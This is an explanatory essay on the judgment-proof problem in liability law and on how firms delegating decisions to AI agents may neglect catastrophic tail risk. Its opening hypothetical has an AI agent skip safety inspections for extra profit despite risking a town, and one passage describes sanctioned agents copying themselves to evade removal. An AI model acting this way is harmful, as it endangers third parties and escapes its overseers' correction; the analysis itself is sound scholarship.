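# Judgment-proof AI decision makers and the incentive to ignore catastrophic tail risk

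## Liability, insolvency and firms that let AI decide

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which a court holds it, or could hold it, liable. People usually use the word for poor defendants, but economists also apply it to rich ones whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. A company with a billion dollars is judgment-proof against an accident that costs ten billion. Because a party can never pay more than it owns, it has little financial reason to guard against losses beyond that amount. This weakened incentive to avoid harm is called the judgment-proof problem. Firms have now begun to give decisions to AI agents, which are systems that choose and take actions toward a goal without a human approving each one. These agents own nothing and no court can punish them, so they may create the same problem, above all for tail risk, meaning a small probability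 of a very large loss.

A hypothetical chemical company has $50 million in total assets and lets an AI agent set its production schedule without anyone reviewing each choice. The agent compares two schedules for the coming year. One stops the plant every month for inspection and earns $10 million. The other skips most of the inspections and earns $11 million, but it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion that would do $5 billion of harm to the town next door. The expected harm is $5 million, five times the extra profit, so the second schedule is worse for the company and the town combined. But the company can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000, far less than the extra $1 million it would earn. An agent instructed to maximise earnings, net of whatever the company would have to pay, would therefore pick the second schedule without any malfunction.

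### How liability deters

Liability is meant to prevent this choice by making the company pay for the harm it causes. The town's loss then becomes the company's loss, and the company gains by spending on safety until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of expected damages. Liability should affect two decisions, because even a very careful firm can do far too much of a dangerous activity. The first is how much care to take, meaning precautions, such as the inspections here, that lower the probability of harm while the activity goes on. The second is the activity level, meaning whether and how much to engage in the risky activity at all. Here that includes whether to make this chemical, how many tonnes to make, and how close to a town to make it.

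Courts assign liability under one of two main rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, since a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether, while under strict liability the same care only makes a payment less likely. Negligence does less to limit how much of a risky activity a firm does, because a firm that inspects properly pays nothing for the explosions that happen anyway. Under either rule, a court can't collect more than the injurer has. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

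Limited liability is different from being judgment-proof, though people often confuse the two. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, whatever the company owes, so the townspeople can't pursue the chemical company's owners once the $50 million is gone. A self-employed driver who owns little besides a van doesn't have this protection but is still judgment-proof for most serious accidents. Limited liability lets wealthy people own a company with few assets without risking the rest of their wealth. *Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which players who put no chips in the pot can still win. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners liable, but they reserve this for cases such as fraud.

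The limit on what a firm can pay weakens its incentive to prevent large harms more than small ones. If the chemical company also risked a $2 million spill, it would have to pay for all the damage, so it would have a full financial incentive to prevent the spill. Above $50 million, it pays for only part of the damage, and at $5 billion it pays one cent on the dollar. The same firm can therefore have a good record on burns and spills but far too little incentive to prevent explosions, and its accident statistics would not reveal this problem until an explosion happened.

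### Three ways to escape a sanction

Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), a comment in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, and Shavell's 1986 article analysed how injurers' precautions change when they escape paying some or all of what they owe. Mitja Kovac, a law and economics scholar at the University of Ljubljana, applied this theory to machines in his 2020 book *Judgement Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Faure, a professor of law, called it the first book to apply law and economics systematically to damage caused by robots and AI.

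For about twenty years, scholars used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separated them in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A judgment-proof injurer can pay no more than the money it has. A defendant disappears when victims never bring it to court because they cannot identify it, the legal time limit runs out, or the lawsuit would cost more than the claim is worth. The chance of disappearing cuts the expected payment by a fraction, whether the harm is small or large. If victims of the chemical company succeeded in one case out of four, its expected payment for the $2 million spill would fall to $500,000, although it could easily afford the full amount. The usual remedy for disappearing defendants is punitive damages, so that the one successful victim in four collects four times the harm. Quadrupling the award for the explosion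 would achieve nothing, because the company cannot pay even the original $5 billion.

A third possibility is that the decision maker is an AI agent, which punishment cannot deter. Damages and prison deter people because people have something to lose and can see the loss coming. The law has nothing of that kind to take from an AI agent. Its operator can retrain it or switch it off, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) counts the removal of a faulty agent among the useful effects of sanctions, but this is more like scrapping a defective machine than fining its owner. The same paper warns that even removal may fail, because a sanctioned agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted business sometimes close it and reopen under another name. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement,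 the standard tools for controlling human agents, will work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. An agent might still behave differently when its instructions mention a penalty, since a model trained on human writing might respond to a threat that no one could carry out. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, because an agent's legal status does not settle the question.

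A company can escape liability by running out of money or staying out of court, but punishment can still deter it while it has assets, licences or future profits to lose. A manager is almost always judgment-proof against a catastrophe, since no salary covers $5 billion, and victims may struggle to identify which manager in a large organisation made the decision. But managers can lose their jobs, their professional standing and sometimes their liberty, so the law can still punish them when a claim for damages is hopeless. An AI agent cannot pay damages or be taken to court, can be hard to identify as the decision maker, and has nothing to lose through punishment.

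"Judgment-proof AI" is a loose phrase, because no court can give judgment against an AI agent. The firm behind the agent is the party that is judgment-proof in the economists' sense. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, also locates the problem in the "existing legal persons engaged with AI".

### The legal status of AI agents

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, concluded that AI has no legal personality and so can neither owe duties nor incur liability. Vicarious liability makes a principal, such as an employer, liable for harm done by its agent. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, because the system commits no legal wrong.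 An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "An AI agent can owe nothing," so liability has to fall on the people and companies around it, chiefly the developer, which builds the AI model, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still dispute causation or foreseeability. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives 1 January 2026 as the law's effective date.

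Legislatures could make AI agents legal persons, as they did with companies. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, accepts that most legal systems could do this but argues that none should for now. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that the manufacturer of a self-driving car could then tell victims to collect from the car, even if the car owned nothing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among those that have enacted one. An Ohio bill would go further. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, reads it as forbidding AI systems to own property, lead a business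 or bear liability.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) dissents, arguing that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, partly because the people behind them may be dead, abroad, hard to find or judgment-proof. An agent would need money to compensate anyone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a modern form of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed on the owner's behalf. Agents would have to carry registered capital or insurance against the damage they might do. But the Roman fund also capped what the owner had to pay. Copying that cap would create a judgment-proof party by design whenever the possible harm exceeded the fund.

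### How far firms have delegated

A few years ago, language models mostly produced text for a person to use. Kolt dates OpenAI's first agent to January 2025. That agent, Operator, used a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Kolt also considers a much more open-ended instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This instruction sets a budget and a target but doesn't specify what the agent may not put at risk.

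Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that AI agents are at work inside most organisations without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and that groups of agents have begun to operate across company boundaries. Disputes over what agents do have already reached the courts. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. These developments fall well short of an agent in sole charge of a plant that could destroy a town, but they suggest that firms may hand over authority bit by bit, and that their boards may not notice when an agent's choices begin to carry a tail risk.

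Whether such a firm would neglect the catastrophe depends on a chain of four questions.

1. **Does anything cap the firm's loss?** If the chemical company owned $10 billion and had to pay for the whole explosion, skipping the inspections would cost it an expected $5 million to gain $1 million. The cap may come from a lack of assets or from legal rules that keep part of the loss away from the firm.

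2. **Does the firm's liability reach the agent's choice?** Economists would look here for pass-through, the transmission of a firm's expected liability into the choices of whoever decides for it. The $10 billion company still gets the dangerous schedule if its agent maximises production profit and nobody has made damages part of the sum. A poor company, on the other hand, could forbid its agent to skip inspections at any price.

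3. **What did human managers add?** A plant manager might have refused the dangerous schedule from fear of prison, fear of dying in the explosion, or plain conscience, and none of these appears in the company's accounts. If such motives were holding the risk down, replacing the manager removes a safeguard while the company's liability stays exactly as it was. If managers were already taking the gamble, delegation changes much less.

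4. **Can the gap be closed?** Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined two remedies: letting only parties with enough assets engage in the activity, and making them insure. Both can improve decisions about risk, and both can shut out firms that have few assets but do worthwhile things. Another approach is gatekeeper liability, which falls on a third party, such as a lender, that could have prevented the harm by refusing its support. With an AI decision maker each of these has an extra step to get through, since a higher insurance premium changes the production schedule only if the agent counts premiums among its costs.

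## How a limit on what can be paid removes the incentive to prevent a catastrophe

In 1986 Shavell reduced the effect of limited assets to a comparison between two sums. Suppose an injurer takes care that costs it x, counted in money. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar's worth of care lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society as a whole is the x that minimises

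x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the injurer bears the cost of its own care, but after an accident it can hand over only what it owns. If its assets are y, it minimises

x + p(x)min(y, h)

where min(y, h) stands for the smaller of y and h. When y is at least as large as h, the two sums are identical and the injurer chooses the care that society would want. When y is smaller, h drops out of the injurer's sum altogether, and it takes the same care whether the harm would be twice its assets or a thousand times its assets.

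Anyone minimising the sum of care and expected loss adds care until the last dollar of it reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. For society, this happens when −p′(x)h = 1, where h is the harm and p′(x) is the rate at which its probability changes as care increases. For the injurer, whose assets y are less than h, it happens when −p′(x)y = 1, so the injurer stops sooner. With very few assets, even the first dollar of care saves the injurer less than a dollar, so it takes no care. Above that point, Shavell proved, care rises with assets. A risk-neutral injurer, which considers only average gains and losses, reaches the socially best level of care when its assets equal the harm.

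### A $100 billion illustration

The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real industry. An accident would do $100 billion of harm. With x in millions of dollars, let

p(x) = 0.01e^(−x/10)

so that the probability is 1% without any care and every further $23 million of care divides it by ten. The best level of care is then 10 ln 100, or about $46 million, which cuts the probability from 1% to 0.01%. A firm with assets of y million dollars does the same calculation with y in place of the harm, and stops at 10 ln(y/1,000). At $1 billion or less, it spends nothing.

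| Firm's assets | Care | Probability of accident | Care plus the firm's expected payment | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $46 million | 0.01% | $56 million | $56 million |
| $10 billion | $23 million | 0.1% | $33 million | $123 million |
| $1 billion | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $1 billion |

The $10 billion firm stands to lose everything it has, and full precautions would cost less than half a per cent of its assets, but it stops spending on them at $23 million. Another $23 million would cut its expected payment by only $9 million, from $10 million to $1 million. Everyone else would benefit greatly from that spending, because it would cut the expected harm from $100 million to $10 million.

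The $1 billion firm saves only $46 million by leaving out the precautions, but doing so adds $990 million to the expected harm.

### Which firms take up the activity

Shavell also let injurers choose whether to engage in the activity. A firm enters if its gain exceeds the cost of its care plus its expected payment, so the fourth column of the table also shows the gain above which each firm enters. The $1 billion firm enters for any gain over $10 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because its expected penalty depends only on the $100 million.

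Suppose the activity would earn each firm that entered $20 million. Firms worth $100 billion and $10 billion would stay out, since taking part would cost them $56 million and $33 million respectively. The $1 billion firm would enter, and so would a firm worth $50 million, whose expected payment is only $500,000. The activity therefore attracts the firms with the least to lose, which are also the ones that take no care. Such firms could fill an industry even if most of the companies considering it were rich enough to be careful.

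### Why negligence holds up better

Suppose courts apply negligence and set due care at $46 million. A firm that complies pays $46 million and no damages. A negligent firm faces the same costs as under strict liability, shown in the fourth column. For the $10 billion firm, those costs are $33 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so it ignores the standard.

The cost of being negligent rises with a firm's assets. For a firm worth more than $1 billion, it is 10 ln(y/1,000) + 10, with both the cost and the firm's assets, y, in millions of dollars. It passes $46 million, the cost of full compliance, when the firm is worth about $37 billion. Firms richer than that comply in full, even though many of them could not pay for half of the harm. Under strict liability, a firm worth $40 billion would spend only $37 million on precautions. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence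 Rule under Limited Liability*, use an equivalent probability curve and find the same threshold, the harm divided by e, or about 37% of the harm. A different curve would move the threshold, but Shavell proved that it is always below the full harm.

Ganuza and Gomez then argue that courts should demand less of firms below the threshold so that those firms will comply. Negligence would cost the $10 billion firm $33 million and compliance would cost it $46 million, so it would choose negligence. If the court lowered its standard to just under $33 million, the firm would comply, and the probability of an accident would fall from 0.1% to about 0.04%. However, the court would have to know how much the firm owned, and a judge might find it hard to explain to victims why a poorer company may lawfully take more risk with their lives.

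The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. A negligent firm can sometimes escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken due care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan added this defence to the model and found that it can erase the advantage. For example, a firm worth $50 billion complies under the simple rule. If it spends $39 million instead, the probability of an accident is 0.02%, and half of those accidents would have happened anyway. The firm owes damages only for the other half, so its expected payment is $5 million, its total cost is $44 million, and complying no longer saves it money. In the illustration, every firm worth less than the full $100 billion would go back to the care it takes under strict liability. How often the defence matters in practice depends on whether firms can prove it, and after a catastrophe it may be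 impossible to show that better precautions would have failed too.

Negligence limits the activity level less effectively, but this matters little in the illustration. A firm that complies enters whenever its gain exceeds $46 million, and ignores only the $10 million of expected harm that remains. The error would be large for an activity that stays dangerous however careful firms are, and it would affect firms of any wealth.

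### Why the distortion falls on the tail

When accidents can vary in size, a firm worth $10 billion has the right incentive to prevent those whose damage it could pay for in full, like the chemical company's spill, but too little incentive to prevent larger ones.

The cap also changes how a firm ranks risks that are equally bad for society. A 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss all carry an expected harm of $100 million. A firm with $10 billion in assets expects to pay $100 million for the first, $10 million for the second and $1 million for the third. In general, if the expected harm is m and the loss L is larger than the firm's assets y, the firm expects to pay my/L, which shrinks as the loss grows. The firm would therefore spend up to $90 million to replace the first risk with the second, although the expected harm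 to the public would be the same. It would even accept a risk with several times the expected harm if the loss were rare and large enough.

A limit on what an injurer can pay most weakens the incentive to take precautions that reduce the size of an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, separate precautions that make an accident less likely, such as a ship's radar, from precautions that make it less harmful, such as lifeboats. In their example, an injurer owns 100 and has a 10% chance of an accident. If it neglects the lifeboats and the harm rises from 120 to 240, its expected payment stays at 10, because it can pay no more than 100 in either case. If it neglects the radar instead and the probability doubles, its expected payment doubles. An injurer that expects to be insolvent after an accident therefore has some incentive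 to prevent the accident but none to reduce the harm.

A firm may deliberately choose precautions that would leave it insolvent after an accident. Suppose a $10 million containment system would limit the harm in the $100 billion illustration to $20 billion. The best plan for society is to install it and spend another $30 million on prevention. A firm worth $30 billion could follow this plan and pay every victim in full, at a total expected cost of $50 million. But it can reduce its expected cost to $44 million by leaving out the containment system and spending $34 million on prevention. Accidents then become rarer but five times as large, and the expected harm rises from $10 million to $33 million. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect. A regulator who looked only at how often accidents happened, or how much the firm spent on preventing them, would think the firm was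 unusually careful.

The size of loss that counts as tail risk in this sense depends on the firm. Shavell mentions fires that could cost more than a nightclub is worth, and drugs whose side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets. AI companies vary in the same way. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem among providers of AI legal services, many of them early-stage companies with limited funds, whose possible liabilities far exceed their assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that the incentives of developers of the most advanced models go wrong especially over catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is what the judgment-proof model predicts for firms with a lot of money.

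### Precautions that come in one piece

In the illustration, a firm can spend any amount on care, but many precautions are all-or-nothing, such as a second cooling system at a plant. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) analyses a firm with one such choice. Spending c lowers the probability of an accident by Δp, and under strict liability the firm spends the money if its assets exceed c/Δp, even if those assets are far less than the harm.

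A firm that is judgment-proof by a wide margin can still have reason to take a precaution that is cheap, effective and impossible to buy in part. If the firms in the illustration had to choose between spending $46 million and spending nothing, any firm worth more than about $4.7 billion would spend it. The $10 billion firm, which took only half the proper care when it could choose any amount, would now take full care. The chemical company that skipped its inspections to earn an extra $1 million would have kept them if it had owned more than $1 billion, a fifth of the harm it risked.

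Angelova and colleagues tested this in a laboratory. Participants playing the firm could pay one unit of experimental currency to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, and an accident could take money from a real person in the room. Under strict liability, the formula implies that paying makes sense for anyone with more than 25 units at stake. As the theory predicts for this kind of choice, participants' investment in safety did not depend on whether they could cover the whole harm. But they invested far more often than predicted when they faced no liability, so money cannot have been their only motive. Field evidence is needed to tell whether real companies behave like the model.

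### Insolvency compared with escape from suit

A firm that victims rarely manage to sue can take exactly the same care as a firm that cannot pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects victims to sue after one accident in ten. Its expected payment per accident is $10 billion, the same amount the insolvent firm would lose, so both spend $23 million on care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed that this equivalence holds in Shavell's setting, where care affects only the probability of an accident and does not use up assets. Earlier writers worked almost entirely in that setting, so they had good reason to treat insolvency and escape from suit as one problem.

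The equivalence disappears once the size of the harm can vary. If a containment system halves the harm to $50 billion, the company that victims sue one time in ten saves an average of $5 billion per accident, so it has some reason to keep a catastrophe from growing. The insolvent firm has no such reason, because it still loses its whole $10 billion.

A firm may have both advantages. If victims of the $10 billion firm could sue it successfully only half the time, it would behave as if it were worth $5 billion, and its spending on care would fall from $23 million to $16 million. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes this combination among AI legal services, whose providers have little money and whose customers turned to AI because they lacked the expertise and resources that a lawsuit requires.

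An injurer with few assets may never be sued. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, add the cost of litigation to the model. When an injurer's assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, its victims have no reason to sue, and the injurer takes no care. This matters mainly for a shell company or a start-up with a few hundred thousand dollars in the bank, since a firm with $10 billion would be worth suing after any catastrophe.

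### When care costs money

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so it doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. This fits a driver who watches the road, but not a firm that buys safety equipment with money that victims could otherwise collect. Shavell noticed this effect but considered it unimportant. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that it can reverse the result. Under strict liability, a firm that might go bankrupt may take either too much care or too little, and its care does not necessarily rise with its wealth.

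Possible bankruptcy acts as a kind of subsidy for care. If an accident bankrupts the firm, a dollar spent on care costs it nothing, because it would have lost that dollar anyway. An accident happens with probability p(x), so Miceli and Segerson put the real price of a dollar of care at 1 − p(x). When the firm could not pay in full, it minimises x + p(x)(y − x). The lower price encourages care, but having less left to lose discourages it, and either effect can be larger.

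For tail risk the subsidy is tiny because the accident is so unlikely. In the illustration it never exceeds one cent on the dollar. Letting care use up assets lowers the $10 billion firm's spending by about $13,000 out of $23 million. A firm worth just over $100 billion does take excess care, but only about $1,000 worth. For an accident with a 40% probability, by contrast, a dollar of care would cost the firm only 60 cents, and Beard's effect could be substantial. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) also finds, by a different route, that excess care requires quite specific assumptions and is likely to be small even when they hold. Beard's theory is correct, but the effect it describes does little to protect people from unlikely catastrophes. Substituting prevention for containment is a more serious source of excess care because it doesn't depend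 on the subsidy.

The choice between liability rules may also depend on whether care takes effort or money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that negligence produces more care than strict liability when care takes effort and the injurer dislikes risk, but that strict liability produces more when care costs money. This appears to contradict Miceli and Segerson, who found that negligence does better even when care costs money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan link MacMinn's result to the causation defence. A negligent firm that can use the defence pays damages less often than it would under strict liability, so it benefits less from the subsidy, which it receives only when it pays. For the $10 billion firm in the illustration, the resulting difference in care is again about $1,000. The defence matters more because it removes the incentive to comply for firms worth between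 $37 billion and $100 billion.

Richer injurers are usually, but not always, safer in these models. Most firms take care both by buying equipment and by paying attention. Friehe and Tabbach show in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* that when both kinds of care are available, giving an injurer more assets can raise the total cost to society.

### Risk aversion

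A risk-neutral firm treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as a cost of $100 million. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $100 million to avoid that risk. People are usually risk-averse about losing everything they own, but economists often treat large firms as risk-neutral because shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

Aversion to ruin makes a capped injurer more careful. If losing the $10 billion firm felt to the people running it like losing $30 billion, they would spend $34 million on care instead of $23 million. If it felt like losing $40 billion, they would also meet the negligence standard. But because of the cap, a harm of $11 billion ruins the injurer just as much as a harm of $100 billion, so risk aversion gives it a stronger reason to avoid ruin but no reason to care how far the harm goes beyond that point.

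Risk aversion does not make a firm with limited liability choose as a fully liable firm would. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet study a risk-averse firm that decides how much to invest in a risky project. With limited liability, the firm always takes more risk than it would if it had to cover all its losses. Once its value falls below a certain level, it invests as much as possible in the project, which they call a "bet for resurrection". A company's initial wealth is therefore a poor guide to its later conduct, because a few bad years can reduce a careful firm's value to the point where the largest gamble is its best option.

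## Evidence from firms that could not pay for the harm they risked

The model predicts that dangerous work will shift towards firms with few assets, and that those firms will take less care than they would if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. Economists can check both predictions against real companies. Nearly all of the evidence comes from industrial disease, oil and gas drilling and toxic waste, where harm happens often enough for them to count cases.

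### Where dangerous work ends up

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make people ill many years after exposure. A company facing large damages has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it time to find a way. Ringleb and Wiggins concentrated on divestiture, in which a large manufacturer stops doing a hazardous job itself and buys the work from a small separate corporation. The small corporation owns little that a court could take and may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s made divestiture more attractive, and Ringleb and Wiggins linked them to a substantial rise in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors.

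They counted firms rather than illnesses, so their result is better evidence of who did the work than of how dangerous it became. A small specialist might even handle a hazardous process more safely than the manufacturer. Small corporations could also have entered these sectors for reasons unrelated to liability, such as a general move towards contracting out that happened to be stronger in hazardous industries.

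A later study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, casts doubt on the rise in the number of small firms but not on the underlying idea. It compares unintended pollution releases across American states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Small firms may have specialised in riskier production processes without necessarily growing in number, so dangerous tasks could have moved to small firms that already existed. The study also found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, although this result appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record had influenced its choice of liability rule.

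Texas provides a better test because a 2001 law there required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance against damages beyond their own assets. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents and clean-ups, the law should have changed their behaviour more than that of large ones. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that it did. Small firms produced less, and their environmental record improved substantially. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

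Both predictions hold here, and the setting rules out the explanation that small drillers polluted more only because they were less competent, since a rule about who pays would then have made little difference to them. But the law did more than restore liability. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record as well as its ability to cover environmental costs, so their scrutiny may explain some of the improvement. The closure of the worst small drillers may also have contributed, because it would raise the average even if no surviving driller changed its methods. Boomhower analyses exit, entry and survival separately for this industry. Knowing which mechanism explains the gain matters a great deal for predicting what a similar law would do elsewhere.

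### What firms do when a court lowers their liability

In 1998, the US Supreme Court made a change in the opposite direction. Under the federal Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million per site. When a subsidiary could not pay, some federal appeals courts had held its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents in some parts of the country a protection that parents elsewhere already had.

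In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. They studied 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each, and could compare plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others.

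Akey and Appel found that the plants' investment in cleaner production, such as modified equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. They found no detectable change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. Pollution control of this kind often has a fixed cost, so a firm either pays for it or goes without, much like the all-or-nothing precautions in the model. The extra pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory requires, because a parent's liability protection has value only when the subsidiary cannot pay its own bill. Investors also seem to have recognized the value of this protection, since the shares of the parents most exposed to the ruling gained about 1% around the oral arguments in the case.

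The effect was stronger where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that such companies skipped pollution control to free money for more urgent needs. That fits the model in which a weakened firm takes larger risks, although they acknowledge that studies in other settings have found mixed evidence that distressed firms do this.

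An increase of 5% to 9% is modest. Plants kept most of their pollution control after the ruling, presumably because permits, inspectors and the subsidiaries' own liability still gave them reasons to. The figure could be too high if parents moved money for pollution control from newly protected plants to their other plants, because the gap between the two groups would then widen by more than total pollution rose. Pounds of waste also measure harm imperfectly, since the same quantity can be far more dangerous at one site than at another.

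### From ordinary pollution to catastrophe

These studies concern frequent, moderate harms. A catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years leaves no annual figures to compare before and after a court ruling. The largest Superfund claims are closer to the catastrophic case. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed. Large, established companies can therefore owe more than they can pay, but the claims alone don't establish whether the prospect of bankruptcy had made these companies careless beforehand.

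In the model, a subsidiary with $10 million that faces a $43 million clean-up is in the same position as a company with $10 billion that faces a $43 billion disaster. Applying the field results to catastrophes assumes that real managers also respond to the ratio of assets to harm and not to the kind of risk, which is doubtful. Landfill managers have seen other companies pay for clean-ups, but nobody has comparable experience of a disaster that has never happened, and people may treat a very small probability as zero. If they do, rich firms will neglect the catastrophe too, so limited assets will not be the cause of the neglect and requiring firms to hold more will not fix it.

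The extension also assumes that a court would hold the firm liable. Trout doubts that courts would do so under current law for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because victims could not show whose agent caused the harm. Even a rich company would escape liability in such a case.

A third assumption is that the other pressures on a firm stay the same as the potential harm grows. Toxic waste can sit unnoticed in a landfill for years, but a catastrophe would immediately draw regulators, journalists and angry customers. If fear of that reaction grows with the size of the disaster, the field studies overstate how much a limit on assets would matter. In theory, however, the limit should matter more for larger disasters, because the firm would pay a smaller share of the harm. In the available studies, where people rather than AI systems made the decisions, firms do respond when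 someone else bears part of the loss, but nobody has measured how strongly they respond to catastrophic tail risk.

### What AI firms could pay

Trout examined whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and could almost certainly have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. A start-up's assets are mostly its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff, which creditors find hard to sell. Staff in California can also take their knowledge to a competitor, because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements.

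Trout was less sure about the companies in between. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have rushed to pull out. The same went for Anthropic, which Trout valued at about $60 billion.

That valuation is out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 25 times as much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts its money on hand before the sale at $131 billion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay 2026) reports that the company itself sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising another $79 billion before fees. Anthropic could therefore pay $20 billion in cash, and it could also pay for the $100 billion accident in the earlier illustration.

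But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and a catastrophe could cost more. Trout cites a 2023 scenario from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, in which a major cyberattack exposes the world economy to losses of $3.5 trillion. The scenario gives a sense of how large a loss can become when many businesses depend on the same systems, as they would if they all used the same AI model. However, it does not involve an AI agent, and no court would charge the whole amount to one company. The table compares three firms on the generous assumption that victims could collect everything listed. The small deployer is the chemical company, and the large one is an invented company about as rich as those four giants.

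| Firm | Resources | Share of $20 billion | Share of $100 billion | Share of $3.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deployer | $50 million | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Large deployer | $300 billion | All | All | 9% |
| Anthropic | $210 billion | All | All | 6% |

Almost any serious accident exceeds the small deployer's limit. The two large firms reach their limits only in the extreme tail, where losses are also hardest to estimate.

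If the large deployer runs its AI agents through a subsidiary with $50 million in assets, it belongs in the first row of the table unless a court pierces the corporate veil. Akey and Appel's results suggest that companies take advantage of this kind of protection when they have it. Ringleb and Wiggins's results suggest that some would instead buy the risky service from a small outside firm.

Victims might also get less than Anthropic's $210 billion. The company has $6.2 billion of debt, and its leases and other agreements commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, suppliers and landlords would claim alongside the victims for at least part of what it had promised them. Lawsuits over a disaster can also take years, so the relevant sum is what the company still has when the court gives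 judgment. Ortutay expects Anthropic to run through its cash quickly if it cannot raise more, while Mowshowitz considers it profitable and calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. They disagree partly because, under accounting rules, the company recorded a rise in its own share value as a loss of about $80 billion.

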